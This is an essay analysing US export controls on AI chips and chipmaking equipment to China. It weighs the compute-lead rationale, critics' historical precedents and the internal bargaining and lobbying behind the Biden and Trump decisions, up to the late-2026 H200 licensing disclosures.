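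CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in 2020, is consistent with this, even though it warned that the energy costs of older chips quickly become unaffordable. The added cost depends on how far behind the chips are. In Khan's table, chips just behind the 5 nm generation cost less than twice as much to use, but much older ones cost 13 or 25 times as much. A short lead therefore protects very little, which is a good reason to want one long enough to protect a great deal.

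The same arithmetic also counts against the 2022 rule. If older chips add up, so do new chips just below the rule's limits, and BIS didn't cap how many of those China could buy. It relied on the link-speed test to separate chips that work well together from chips that don't. Sullivan now says that test "didn't make sense". Buchanan told ChinaTalk he would have liked to restrict HBM sooner and to use performance density, which BIS adopted in 2023, from the start. A limit on total compute, like the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule, follows much more directly from the theory.

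A newer argument for the controls does not depend on how chips compare. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. This strengthens the case today, but it was not the reasoning behind the 2022 rule.

### Why act in October 2022

Two months after the rule, Rasser and Wolf (2022) defended its timing in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. Martijn Rasser is a former CIA officer, and his co-author is the same Kevin Wolf. They responded to the objection that Washington should have waited. According to that objection, the compute needed for a leading model's final training run was doubling about every ten months, so China might soon depend even more on American chips, and cutting it off later would hurt it more.

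Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could count on that future leverage. China was hiding more of its progress and joint research was declining, so officials would find it increasingly hard to judge the best moment to use it. Researchers might also find ways to train good models with much less compute. Rasser and Wolf accepted that the controls would make Beijing more eager to replace American technology, but China had already missed the targets it set for its chip industry in 2015, and it was short of skills and components that money alone could not buy. They worried more that companies in other countries would start making chips and equipment without American content, and said the administration had taken a "calculated risk" on that.

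Part of this defence also weakens the case for the policy. If researchers learn to train good models with far less compute, the United States loses future leverage, but denying chips also achieves less from the start.

The ten-month doubling gives a rough idea of how long the controls can delay China. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in just under three years. If both countries' compute grew that fast, China would be almost three years behind with a tenth of America's compute and about 16 months behind with a third. Better algorithms or copied models would shorten those delays.

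The case for acting quickly is weaker for chips than for the lithography machines that print them. At a doubling every ten months, the compute needed for a leading model grows about 28-fold in four years, so the chips China might have bought in 2022 would be only a small part of what it needed in 2026. Denying China chips early matters mainly if an early lead builds on itself, for example because better models help engineers design the next ones. Lithography machines can print chips for many years, so those China bought before the controls remained useful.

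### What the time is for

Buchanan concedes that a lead in compute only buys time, and told ChinaTalk that if the United States does not use that time, "we get zero points". He fears that American companies will build the best AI but other countries' armed forces will put it to better use. Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe in the Second. Keeping the lead also requires building data centres at home, which limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are hindering, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study.

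The Biden administration had plans for using the time. In his speech, Sullivan listed protecting technology third, after investing in science and industry and recruiting talent. He cited the CHIPS Act, which set aside $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

Buchanan also says the controls made sense without assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. When officials justified the rule, he says, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, which need powerful computers whatever happens in AI. Chhabra is more candid about this. He told ChinaTalk that weapons modelling was the easiest reason for people to grasp in 2022, but that it uses too few chips for export controls to make much difference. (He now leads national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that supports the controls, so he has an interest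 in stressing AI.)

If Chhabra is right, the weapons argument cannot justify such a broad rule. But a weaker version of Buchanan's claim holds. AI far short of human level could help an army plan operations, run logistics and break into computer networks, and doing so on a large scale would take many chips. BIS named military planning and logistics among its reasons in 2022. The case for the policy thus depends on AI being very useful to armed forces, and how useful it is depends partly on how fast it improves. Some officials, however, told the Carnegie Endowment's researchers that the restrictions were essential to winning a race to AGI.

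### Gaps that the planners had foreseen

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that China could not quickly replace what it lost. Khan's forecast of how long China would take to build its own lithography machines matters only if China cannot buy them elsewhere. He therefore argued in his 2021 paper that the countries that made a machine should restrict it only if all of them did.

In October 2022 Washington acted without the Netherlands and Japan. It limited its controls to American machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, but Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could develop substitutes within months. ASML could also keep selling immersion lithography machines to China. Khan had written in 2019 that without advanced equipment of this kind, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90 nm chips.

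Officials had a reason to impose controls before Japan and the Netherlands did. Khan had suggested that the United States could win over both governments by giving up some of its own companies' sales. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, expected a deal within nine months. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, so Chinese factories had most of a year to stock up on equipment.

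In 2022, Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to force allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he preferred to negotiate because coercing allies does lasting damage, though he accepts that China got more equipment as a result. A strategist could reasonably make that choice, but it meant the policy moved slowest on equipment, where speed mattered most.

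The planners also foresaw that Chinese companies might rent chips abroad. Khan listed controls on cloud computing among his options in January 2021. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf pointed out that Chinese developers could use computers outside China, because American and allied controls generally did not prohibit it. BIS did not clearly restrict such rentals until November 2026, nearly six years after Khan's paper. Ignorance is a poor explanation for that delay, but it is harder to tell whether officials doubted their legal authority or gave in to companies that profited from the rentals.

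## The case that the controls rest on a misunderstanding

In *The End of Export Controls*, an essay for CSIS, James Lewis wrote that fear of China using advanced chips for AI "reflects a misunderstanding of artificial intelligence technology". He also thinks officials ignored decades of experience with controls that backfired. Lewis helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, a loose 1996 agreement through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Other critics add that officials misjudged how China would respond.

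Lewis wrote the essay in the summer of 2023, so he was judging the original 2022 rules, before BIS revised them that October. He mentions Huawei's plan to use Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones, which Reuters reported on 12 July in Kirton's *China's Huawei Poised to Overcome US Ban* (2023). He writes as if the phone, which went on sale at the end of August, had not yet been released.

He objects to banning the chips themselves, but he does not call the whole policy ignorant. He considers slowing China's chip industry a good goal, and says that work with Japan and the Netherlands to block chipmaking equipment has set China back years. That assessment was too favorable, since both countries' new controls were only then coming into force, though he may have had in mind EUV machines, which the Dutch government had kept from China since 2019.

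### Older chips and better algorithms

Lewis devotes one sentence to the charge that officials misunderstood AI, and his only support is a comparison with failed attempts 20 years earlier to keep fast computers from China. He gives a fuller reason in a later article for CEPA, written during the debate over the H200, where he argues that a buyer can combine older chips to do the work of the best ones.

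Officials believed that too, which is why they abandoned the two-generation lead. They concluded that the lead had to be longer, whereas Lewis concludes that no lead is worth much. Who is right depends on how many older chips China can get. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020, but the US has restricted its export to China since 2022, so a Chinese company that wants 50,000 of them has to smuggle them, rent them or find a domestic substitute.

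The argument from algorithmic progress is stronger. Researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous for it in 2025. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (spring 2025), citing a Chinese team that won a conference award for outperforming high-end hardware with weaker chips.

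More efficient training methods can weaken the controls without erasing the American lead in compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that can do some military job takes 1,000 units of compute to train, and that China has 300 units while the United States has 3,000. If someone finds a method that needs a quarter as much, the model takes 250 units and China can train it despite the controls. But if the method is public, American companies can use it too, and they still have ten times as much compute for the next model.

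Better algorithms therefore undermine a policy of denying China a fixed ability, such as simulating a nuclear weapon. They do much less to undermine a policy of staying ahead, the goal Sullivan announced in September 2022. David Feith, who worked on technology policy in Trump's National Security Council, argues that compute will probably decide the competition because frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. A country with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and use its systems more widely.

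Some critics think the scale of training matters less than it did. Hsu, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, writes that denying individual chips has less strategic weight than it once did, and that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment will drive the next phase. Hsu may be right, but data centres are useful mostly because of the chips inside them.

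The Brookings commentary *If Superintelligence Isn't Imminent* (February 2026) went further and said that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". AI has since improved too quickly for that to be a safe basis for policy. The commentary also concedes that a blockade on the best chips might have made sense in 2022, when many experts expected more compute to keep producing better models. Anyone who accepts this can argue that the theory behind the controls is out of date, but not that officials were ignorant to hold it at the time.

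Lewis doesn't discuss the scaling-law experiments that persuaded Buchanan and his colleagues that compute was central. To show that officials misunderstood AI, he would need to explain what was wrong with those experiments, or why a better model would not help an army.

### Whether the ban created its own competitors

China was trying to build a chip industry long before the controls. According to ITIF, the government set up an investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, another of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion, or $47.5 billion, in 2024. Ansgar Baums argues in his Stimson Center article that the earlier money achieved little, partly because of corruption but mainly because Chinese companies were competing abroad and preferred foreign chips, which were better and cheaper.

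New suppliers struggle to catch up because companies that make chips or chipmaking machines improve them by seeing how they fail in customers' hands, and no factory manager wants an unproven machine when a proven one is for sale. Baums quotes a Chinese technology blogger, Boss Dai, who says that Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC used to pay little attention to small Chinese suppliers for this reason. On this account, those suppliers gained customers once Washington cut off the foreign products, which Beijing had been unable to achieve with subsidies.

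Export controls could greatly increase Chinese chip designers' sales. If Chinese companies spent $20 billion a year on AI chips (an invented figure) and Nvidia had 95 per cent of those sales, domestic designers would earn about $1 billion. A complete ban would open the other $19 billion to them, provided they could make enough chips.

The timing is less favourable to Baums. One sign he cites that the controls made Beijing serious is a set of corruption investigations of half a dozen Chinese chip managers, but these took place in the summer of 2022, several months before the October rule. Earlier American actions may have prompted them. Steinfeld (2025) recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. China therefore had good reason to fear dependence before Biden took office. The October 2022 rule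 added a threat to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which until then could buy Nvidia's best chips freely.

Defenders of the controls say that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that nothing Washington could do, even lifting the controls, would persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking equipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024). Baums partly agrees. He thinks the damage is done and that China would continue even if the United States reversed course. But the two sides are answering different questions, because China's government may have been determined to become self-sufficient all along, while its companies kept buying foreign chips until they had no choice.

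In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024), Carnegie Mellon economist Lee Branstetter says he does not oppose the controls but expects them to have only a limited, short-run effect on the technology gap. He notes that Huawei replaced restricted components with "unanticipated speed", and that an ally or company becomes more likely to stop complying as the controls cost them more.

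His phrase is a fairer criticism than the claim that officials never considered substitution. Buchanan had warned of that danger in 2020, and the administration restricted machines and design software partly because of it. Officials may still have underestimated how fast Chinese companies would adapt.

Lewis used Huawei's phone to illustrate how controls lead countries to create replacements, but it is weaker evidence than it looked because SMIC made its processor with machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, according to Fortune (2024). The chip was still more advanced than Washington had hoped China could make. But it shows what China could do with foreign equipment, which supports Lewis's view that controls should focus on the machines.

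### Four precedents

Lewis draws on the history of American controls on machine tools, satellites, encryption and fast computers. He says that in each case the controls damaged American industry and encouraged others to build substitutes. He gives almost no figures, and some of the cases support his argument much better than others.

In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had advanced new propellers that made them much harder to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the milling machines that shaped the propellers. The sales broke the rules of CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist countries from 1949 to 1994. According to Lewis, Washington responded with controls so tight that most American machine-tool makers went out of business.

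Most of the damage came earlier, however. By 1986 imports supplied about half of the American market, largely because Japanese firms had been quicker to develop cheap computer-controlled machines. At the end of that year the Reagan administration got Japan and Taiwan to limit their shipments. Export controls may have hurt an industry that was already in trouble, but they did not start its decline.

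The Soviet Union got the equipment it wanted because allies did not hold to the controls. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*. The case is a better argument for getting allies to cooperate than for selling chips. It is also a problem for Lewis, because a machine tool is more like chipmaking equipment than like a chip. If controls on machine tools backfire, the equipment controls he supports might too.

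Satellites are a better example for him. American companies used to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, and Congress became alarmed that China was learning from them how to make its rockets more reliable. From March 1999 the United States regulated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions and did not allow them to be launched from China. European manufacturers, some of them subsidised, switched to non-American suppliers and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", a reference to the American arms regulations. By the industry's figures, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60 per cent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 per cent in the mid-2000s. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because several American satellite-phone ventures that had been big customers went bankrupt.

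China lost nearly all its foreign launch business for about six years, until it launched a European-built satellite without American parts in 2005. Its own space programme carried on. But Lewis was wrong to write in 2023 that China "now launches more satellites than the United States". SpaceX alone put nearly 2,000 into orbit that year, about ten times China's total. The CEPA version of his argument drops the claim and says only that China's Long March is one of the world's most successful rockets.

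Satellite makers in friendly countries could escape American arms regulations by removing American parts. The foreign direct product rule makes such a response harder for AI chips, because a chipmaker would need an advanced factory without American machines, and nobody has one. The risk is greater for chipmaking equipment, since Japanese and Dutch toolmakers can compete with American ones. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) warned of this risk three months after the first controls.

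Encryption is the weakest precedent for chips. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined student to try them all. A strong 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. Foreign programmers supplied the strong encryption instead, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. One free package, written in Australia, became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web later used.

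Lewis says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington relaxed its encryption export rules. Some security firms in Ireland, Germany and Israel did win business because of the controls, but Netscape and Microsoft still dominated web browsers throughout. The controls failed because encryption is mathematics, which anyone can copy for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had the source code of his encryption program printed as a book because the rules didn't cover books, but no similar workaround exists for a physical chip like the H100.

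The closest precedent is the control of fast computers in the 1990s. The government set limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, with an adjustment for bit length much like the one in TPP. In 1996 an exporter needed a licence to sell a Chinese military user any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The government then raised the limit repeatedly, to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. That is a 95-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every eleven months. Individual processors were improving much more slowly, but ordinary machines with many processors were becoming common. Lewis recalls a 1999 Apple commercial in which tanks surrounded a Mac that was supposedly too dangerous to export.

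American companies lost little from these controls, and Intel kept selling processors worldwide, including to China. The controls didn't achieve much either. In 2010, China's National University of Defense Technology built the world's fastest supercomputer with Intel and Nvidia chips. A year after the Obama administration's 2015 ban on Intel's sales, a different Chinese machine took first place with processors designed in China. Engineers had been developing that line of processors for about a decade, so the ban didn't create it, but the ban also failed to stop China from leading.

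According to CEPA, the MTOPS limits failed because buyers could combine slower chips and officials had to keep raising the threshold to match what foreigners could buy elsewhere. The threshold is less of a problem today, because BIS meant to keep its 2022 limits fixed and nobody outside the United States sells an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. Lewis also objects that chips are made in the billions. That is true of chips in general, but AI chips sell in the millions, mostly to companies that run large data centres. They are therefore easier to track than personal computers, though smugglers still get many through.

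The new rules did, however, repeat a known weakness by failing to stop buyers from combining slower chips. BIS relied on the link-speed test to prevent this, but Nvidia's A800 passed that test. The 2022 rules also left Chinese companies free to rent chips in data centres abroad. Officials had evidently learned of the problem with combining chips, but their remedy was poor, and this is the strongest support in Lewis's history for the charge of uninformed policymaking.

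### What the Cold War record can prove

Lewis chose these cases because they went badly, so they do not show how often controls fail. His later article adds two more: commercial imaging satellites, where cautious licensing let foreign rivals catch up, and Turkey, which built its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any. He also thinks some controls worked, such as those on designs for military jet engine components, and he credits others with slowing Iran's and North Korea's weapons programmes. Nobody seems to have counted the successes along with the failures, as a fair test would require.

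Even for the Cold War as a whole, it is unclear how much export controls achieved. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that they played a critical role in the West's victory, helped greatly by the Soviet Union's isolation. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) finds little hard evidence either way and notes that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about the controls, because allies often did not join in and the Soviets usually found substitutes.

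*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives estimates of the American lead over the Soviet Union that are hard to reconcile. In 1978, the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. A later Pentagon estimate, based on documents from a Soviet source, put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s. By the same estimate, the lead shrank to between four and six years over the next decade as Soviet agents stole or bought what they needed. The Pentagon could hardly have known how much of the lead came from controls if it could not settle how large the lead was.

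*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the gap to the Soviet economy. Soviet factories obtained a great deal of Western technology but struggled to use it. Managers at one chemical plant had British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and make three anticlockwise turns. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving technology, so a control that slowed the Soviet Union might slow China less. That is a serious warning for the policy's defenders, although AI chips depend on far fewer suppliers than most of the goods on CoCom's lists.

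The same history partly supports Lewis's preference for restricting machines. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued that the government should worry less about finished products than about the know-how to design and make them. But both civilian and military factories use that know-how, so following this advice led American officials to keep widening the controls, and allies grew less willing to enforce them.

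None of this shows that officials in 2022 had forgotten the past, since Sullivan explained in his speech why he was giving up the policy of keeping only a two-generation lead. The government may still not have studied the record carefully. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that it needs better analytic capabilities for making chip policy.

### Selling the chips and restricting the machines

The critics broadly agree that Washington should let China buy American chips, except for sales to the military, and work with allies to keep it from buying chipmaking machines. ITIF says it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". In *H200*, which republishes his history on his own site for the H200 debate, Lewis says the lesson is to capture the market.

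Critics of the controls expect that selling chips to China would earn Nvidia money for research and take customers from Huawei. They also expect that Chinese programmers would keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to switch to another company's chips, and that China would remain vulnerable if the US cut off supplies in a crisis. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that sales would keep China dependent when he persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20 in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Some Treasury officials had taken a similar view under Biden.

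Huang has an obvious interest in the answer, since his company reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions. Technology companies help fund ITIF. Lewis has no such direct stake, though CSIS and CEPA both accept corporate donations. These interests are a reason to check the details, though they don't make the critics wrong. ITIF's article on how officials mishandled chip policy mistakenly describes the H20 as comparable to the H100 in its specifications. The H20 has more memory, which makes it good at running models, but its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

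The argument that losing Chinese sales would reduce research funding is weak for Nvidia. In the year to January 2025, it had about $130 billion in revenue, including about $17 billion from China, and spent $13 billion on research. It could have paid for all of that research without any sales to China. As long as factories can't keep up with demand, it can also sell other customers most of the chips it would have sent to China.

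Equipment makers are much more exposed to China. Applied Materials and Lam Research each got roughly 40 per cent of their revenue there in 2024. The Asia Society has published a warning that the controls will cripple American toolmakers, and cites a New York Fed study that found significant costs for the firms whose technology the controls are meant to protect. Critics who worry about lost revenue should therefore worry most about the restrictions that Lewis and ITIF want to keep. ITIF acknowledges the cost and hopes that toolmakers can find new customers in friendly countries.

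The two halves of the proposal are also in tension. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips a year and Huawei can make only one million because it lacks good machines. If Nvidia sells China another million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has twice as many chips. Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei only when Huawei can make more chips than it can sell. So the better the equipment controls work, the less a chip ban helps Huawei, and the weaker the case for selling China chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) defends the controls by arguing that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

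Lewis could answer that controls on chipmaking machines leak, as SMIC's phone chip shows, and that Huawei will eventually have enough capacity. Chinese programmers who use Huawei's chips in the meantime will build software for them and may not return to Nvidia. This is probably the best argument for selling to China, because those habits would be hard to reverse later. But it requires Chinese companies to be free to choose Nvidia.

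Beijing also influences whether chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. It held back imports of the H200 for months after Washington allowed them, and by July 2026 it was reportedly letting Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some while still pushing its industry towards self-sufficiency, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tight controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China is deliberately buying American chips to stay near the frontier now while subsidising its own for later, because it knows that Washington could cut it off at any time. If so, selling chips would earn Nvidia money and help Chinese AI without keeping China dependent for long.

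Khan's 2021 paper recommended almost the same policy as Lewis. Khan later joined the White House, and the administration chose the wider ban. At least one official who worked on the policy therefore knew about the critics' alternative, so ignorance of it cannot explain why the government decided against it.

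## The case that the rules come from bargaining and lobbying

Inside the Biden administration, the Treasury argued for keeping China dependent on American chips, and lost. Such disputes are the main evidence for applying Graham Allison's bargaining model to the controls. On this view, each rule depended on which officials could persuade the president or delay the paperwork at the time, and on the companies that lobbied those officials. The two best-documented disputes took place in 2021–22 and 2025–26, though many of the people who described them did so anonymously.

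### Ten months of argument

The government had an initial plan by late 2021 but did not issue the controls until October 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment history by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, the National Security Council (NSC), the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments spent much of that time arguing with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. They all accepted that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work.

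The Treasury, under Janet Yellen and her deputy Wally Adeyemo, predicted that China would catch up whatever Washington did. If the United States stopped selling China its best chips, Beijing would build its own industry and end up about as capable but less dependent. If China kept buying, American negotiators would have more leverage in talks about AI. Treasury officials did not trust Beijing and thought it had a record of stealing technology and breaking promises, but they cared more about keeping the two economies tied together. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, tended to agree.

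The NSC expected China to struggle for a long time to build its own chipmaking machines. It also doubted that China would stay dependent on American technology, since Xi Jinping was already trying to replace it, and believed that in the meantime the chips would help China's army and hackers build AI models. Both sides were therefore forecasting how fast China could replace what it lost, and an informed person could have held either forecast in 2021.

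Biden eventually sided with the NSC. According to Carnegie, he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. That reasoning does not address the Treasury's argument that a ban would leave China nearly as dangerous and harder to influence.

Biden's instructions left room for argument. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously. Some recalled him asking for "surgical" controls, and four said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the wider economic and technological competition with China. The administration's slogan, "small yard, high fence", was also vague. A former senior official told Carnegie that it meant "too many things to too many people". Vague wording helps people who disagree accept the same policy, but they then have to argue again over each new rule.

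Carnegie concludes that the internal debate and industry lobbying delayed the decision and made the controls more cautious, with gradual yearly updates. On the NSC's own theory, the delay seriously weakened the controls, because it lasted about as long as the compute behind leading models took to double, and Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 for most of that time. The yearly updates also weakened the controls by leaving Nvidia a year in which it could sell the A800. If the updates were partly a compromise, that year of sales was partly a result of it.

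The Wire China instead attributes the delay to slow talks with Japan and the Netherlands, reporting that Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022. If so, the Treasury's resistance explains only the first few months. Waiting for allies would also have been good strategy, since Saif Khan had advised in a 2021 paper against restricting machines that other countries could supply. Both accounts may be right, if Biden approved the controls in principle and departments kept arguing about the details.

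In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One official told Carnegie that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The missiles mattered because relations with Beijing were already so bad that the controls could do less further damage, not because they had any bearing on how compute drives AI. But a former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the crisis, and Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The crisis probably made the decision easier, but the H100 gave officials a good reason to act at about that time anyway.

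### What lobbying achieved under Biden

An unnamed NSC official described lobbying by firms such as Nvidia as a "scorched-earth campaign" in which they predicted terrible damage to the American chip industry. Carnegie calls those warnings dubious, because demand elsewhere was growing and factories had limited capacity.

It is unclear how much of this campaign came before the first rule. Carnegie says officials worked in relative secrecy, and The Wire China says the controls surprised Nvidia. The company could have lobbied against chip controls in general, but it could hardly have contested details it did not know, so it probably had little influence on the October 2022 text.

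Nvidia did little better afterwards. In 2023, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China, Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed letting it sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled. A former senior Commerce official said Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", and might have had more say over where the line went if it had accepted one.

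The equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. But they also cooperated with officials, and a person familiar with the talks thinks they persuaded many of them to settle for narrow rules that let the companies keep doing a lot of business in China. Carnegie says toolmakers were more supportive of the controls because they depended less on China. That is hard to reconcile with Applied Materials' and Lam's large Chinese sales, and their cooperation looks more like a lobbying tactic.

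Allied governments also won concessions. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Both already had their own controls, so the exemption had some strategic logic, but those controls were looser than Washington wanted.

From what is known, the October 2022 rule looks more like a win for the NSC than a compromise, which would probably have matched nobody's proposal. Bargaining seems instead to have affected the timing and the pace of later updates. The late-2021 plan could change that judgement, but it is still secret. For example, it could show whether the weak link-speed test was the NSC's own mistake from the start or was added during the ten months of argument, perhaps as a concession.

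### Why Washington began selling again

The Trump administration's decisions on the H20 and H200 fit the bargaining view better. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that Washington should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology while holding back the best chips. He also linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". In August, Trump said the H20 was obsolete and that Huawei had a similar chip.

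Any of these reasons could justify the sales, but they don't fit together well. If the H20 was obsolete and China already had an equivalent, it was a poor bargaining chip for magnets and unlikely to make anyone dependent. The claim about Huawei also depended on how many chips it could make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far too few to replace Nvidia's.

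By December, when Trump approved exports of the H200, officials had apparently changed their minds about Huawei. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that they thought Huawei's best systems matched Nvidia's in performance and that the company could make a few million AI chips in 2026. If officials based this view on new intelligence, the H200 decision followed the evidence, as a reasoned policy should. But they published no analysis, and Trump's announcement also stressed American jobs and the government's 25 per cent share of the sales.

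That share is hard to explain as a security measure, because a fee doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. It gave the government a financial interest in approving sales. US law bars BIS from charging for licence applications, which may explain why the government collects the money as a tariff.

Some officials told The Wire China that the H20 deal resulted from a lack of expertise in the White House, where the NSC had lost much of its technical staff, rather than from a deliberate change of strategy. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," said one former official. Current and former officials also said that export controls had become a lower priority at Commerce than trade talks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had struggled to influence the Biden administration, now made his case directly to Trump. The officials' account supports the bargaining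 view, but it also supports the charge of uninformed policymaking, since a president without expert staff is easier for a visiting chief executive to persuade.

The White House denies that it changed course. Its spokesman said in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) that the administration "has been very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips for American innovators. This is partly true, since the administration has allowed sales of the older H20 and H200 while withholding Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, much like the old policy of staying a generation or two ahead. But a policy of selling older chips does not explain why the administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

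### 880,000 approvals and few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS's licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips, covering December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000.

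BIS approved about a quarter of what companies asked for. Even if every approved chip had only the H200's total processing performance, the approvals would still total about 17 times the cap that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have set for a typical middle-tier country through 2027.

Outlook India lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. But being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself stop a company from buying American chips, and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

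Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia could ship 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent, and that AMD could ship the same number to DiDi, a ride-hailing company. The matching numbers suggest that BIS set a standard ceiling on each supplier's sales to a buyer. A ceiling is a sensible precaution, but a case-by-case review would probably not conclude that DiDi needed as many AMD chips as Alibaba needed H200s.

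Few of the chips had arrived by that summer because Beijing was restricting imports. The records listed these orders as "not shipped", and in July 2026 Kessler told the House committee that deliveries had begun but were very few. The low deliveries matter for judging the effect on Chinese AI, but they are weak evidence of how Washington made its decision, because BIS had approved the sales before it knew how many chips China would accept.

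Chinese companies also commented on the terms. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 2 December that Kessler had sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. According to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter passed the conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and collected their edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call with several government agencies.

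The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, under a heading saying that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. The testimony it describes does not go that far, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, and the H200 conditions require Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. Still, the buyers were the companies the conditions were supposed to restrain, and they could comment privately before the public saw anything. Comparing the draft with the final conditions would show how much they gained.

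Lawmakers have also asked about Nvidia's reported $25 million donation towards Trump's new ballroom. Huang told the House committee that the White House had solicited it, according to Mast's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The donation alone does not show that Nvidia got anything in return.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

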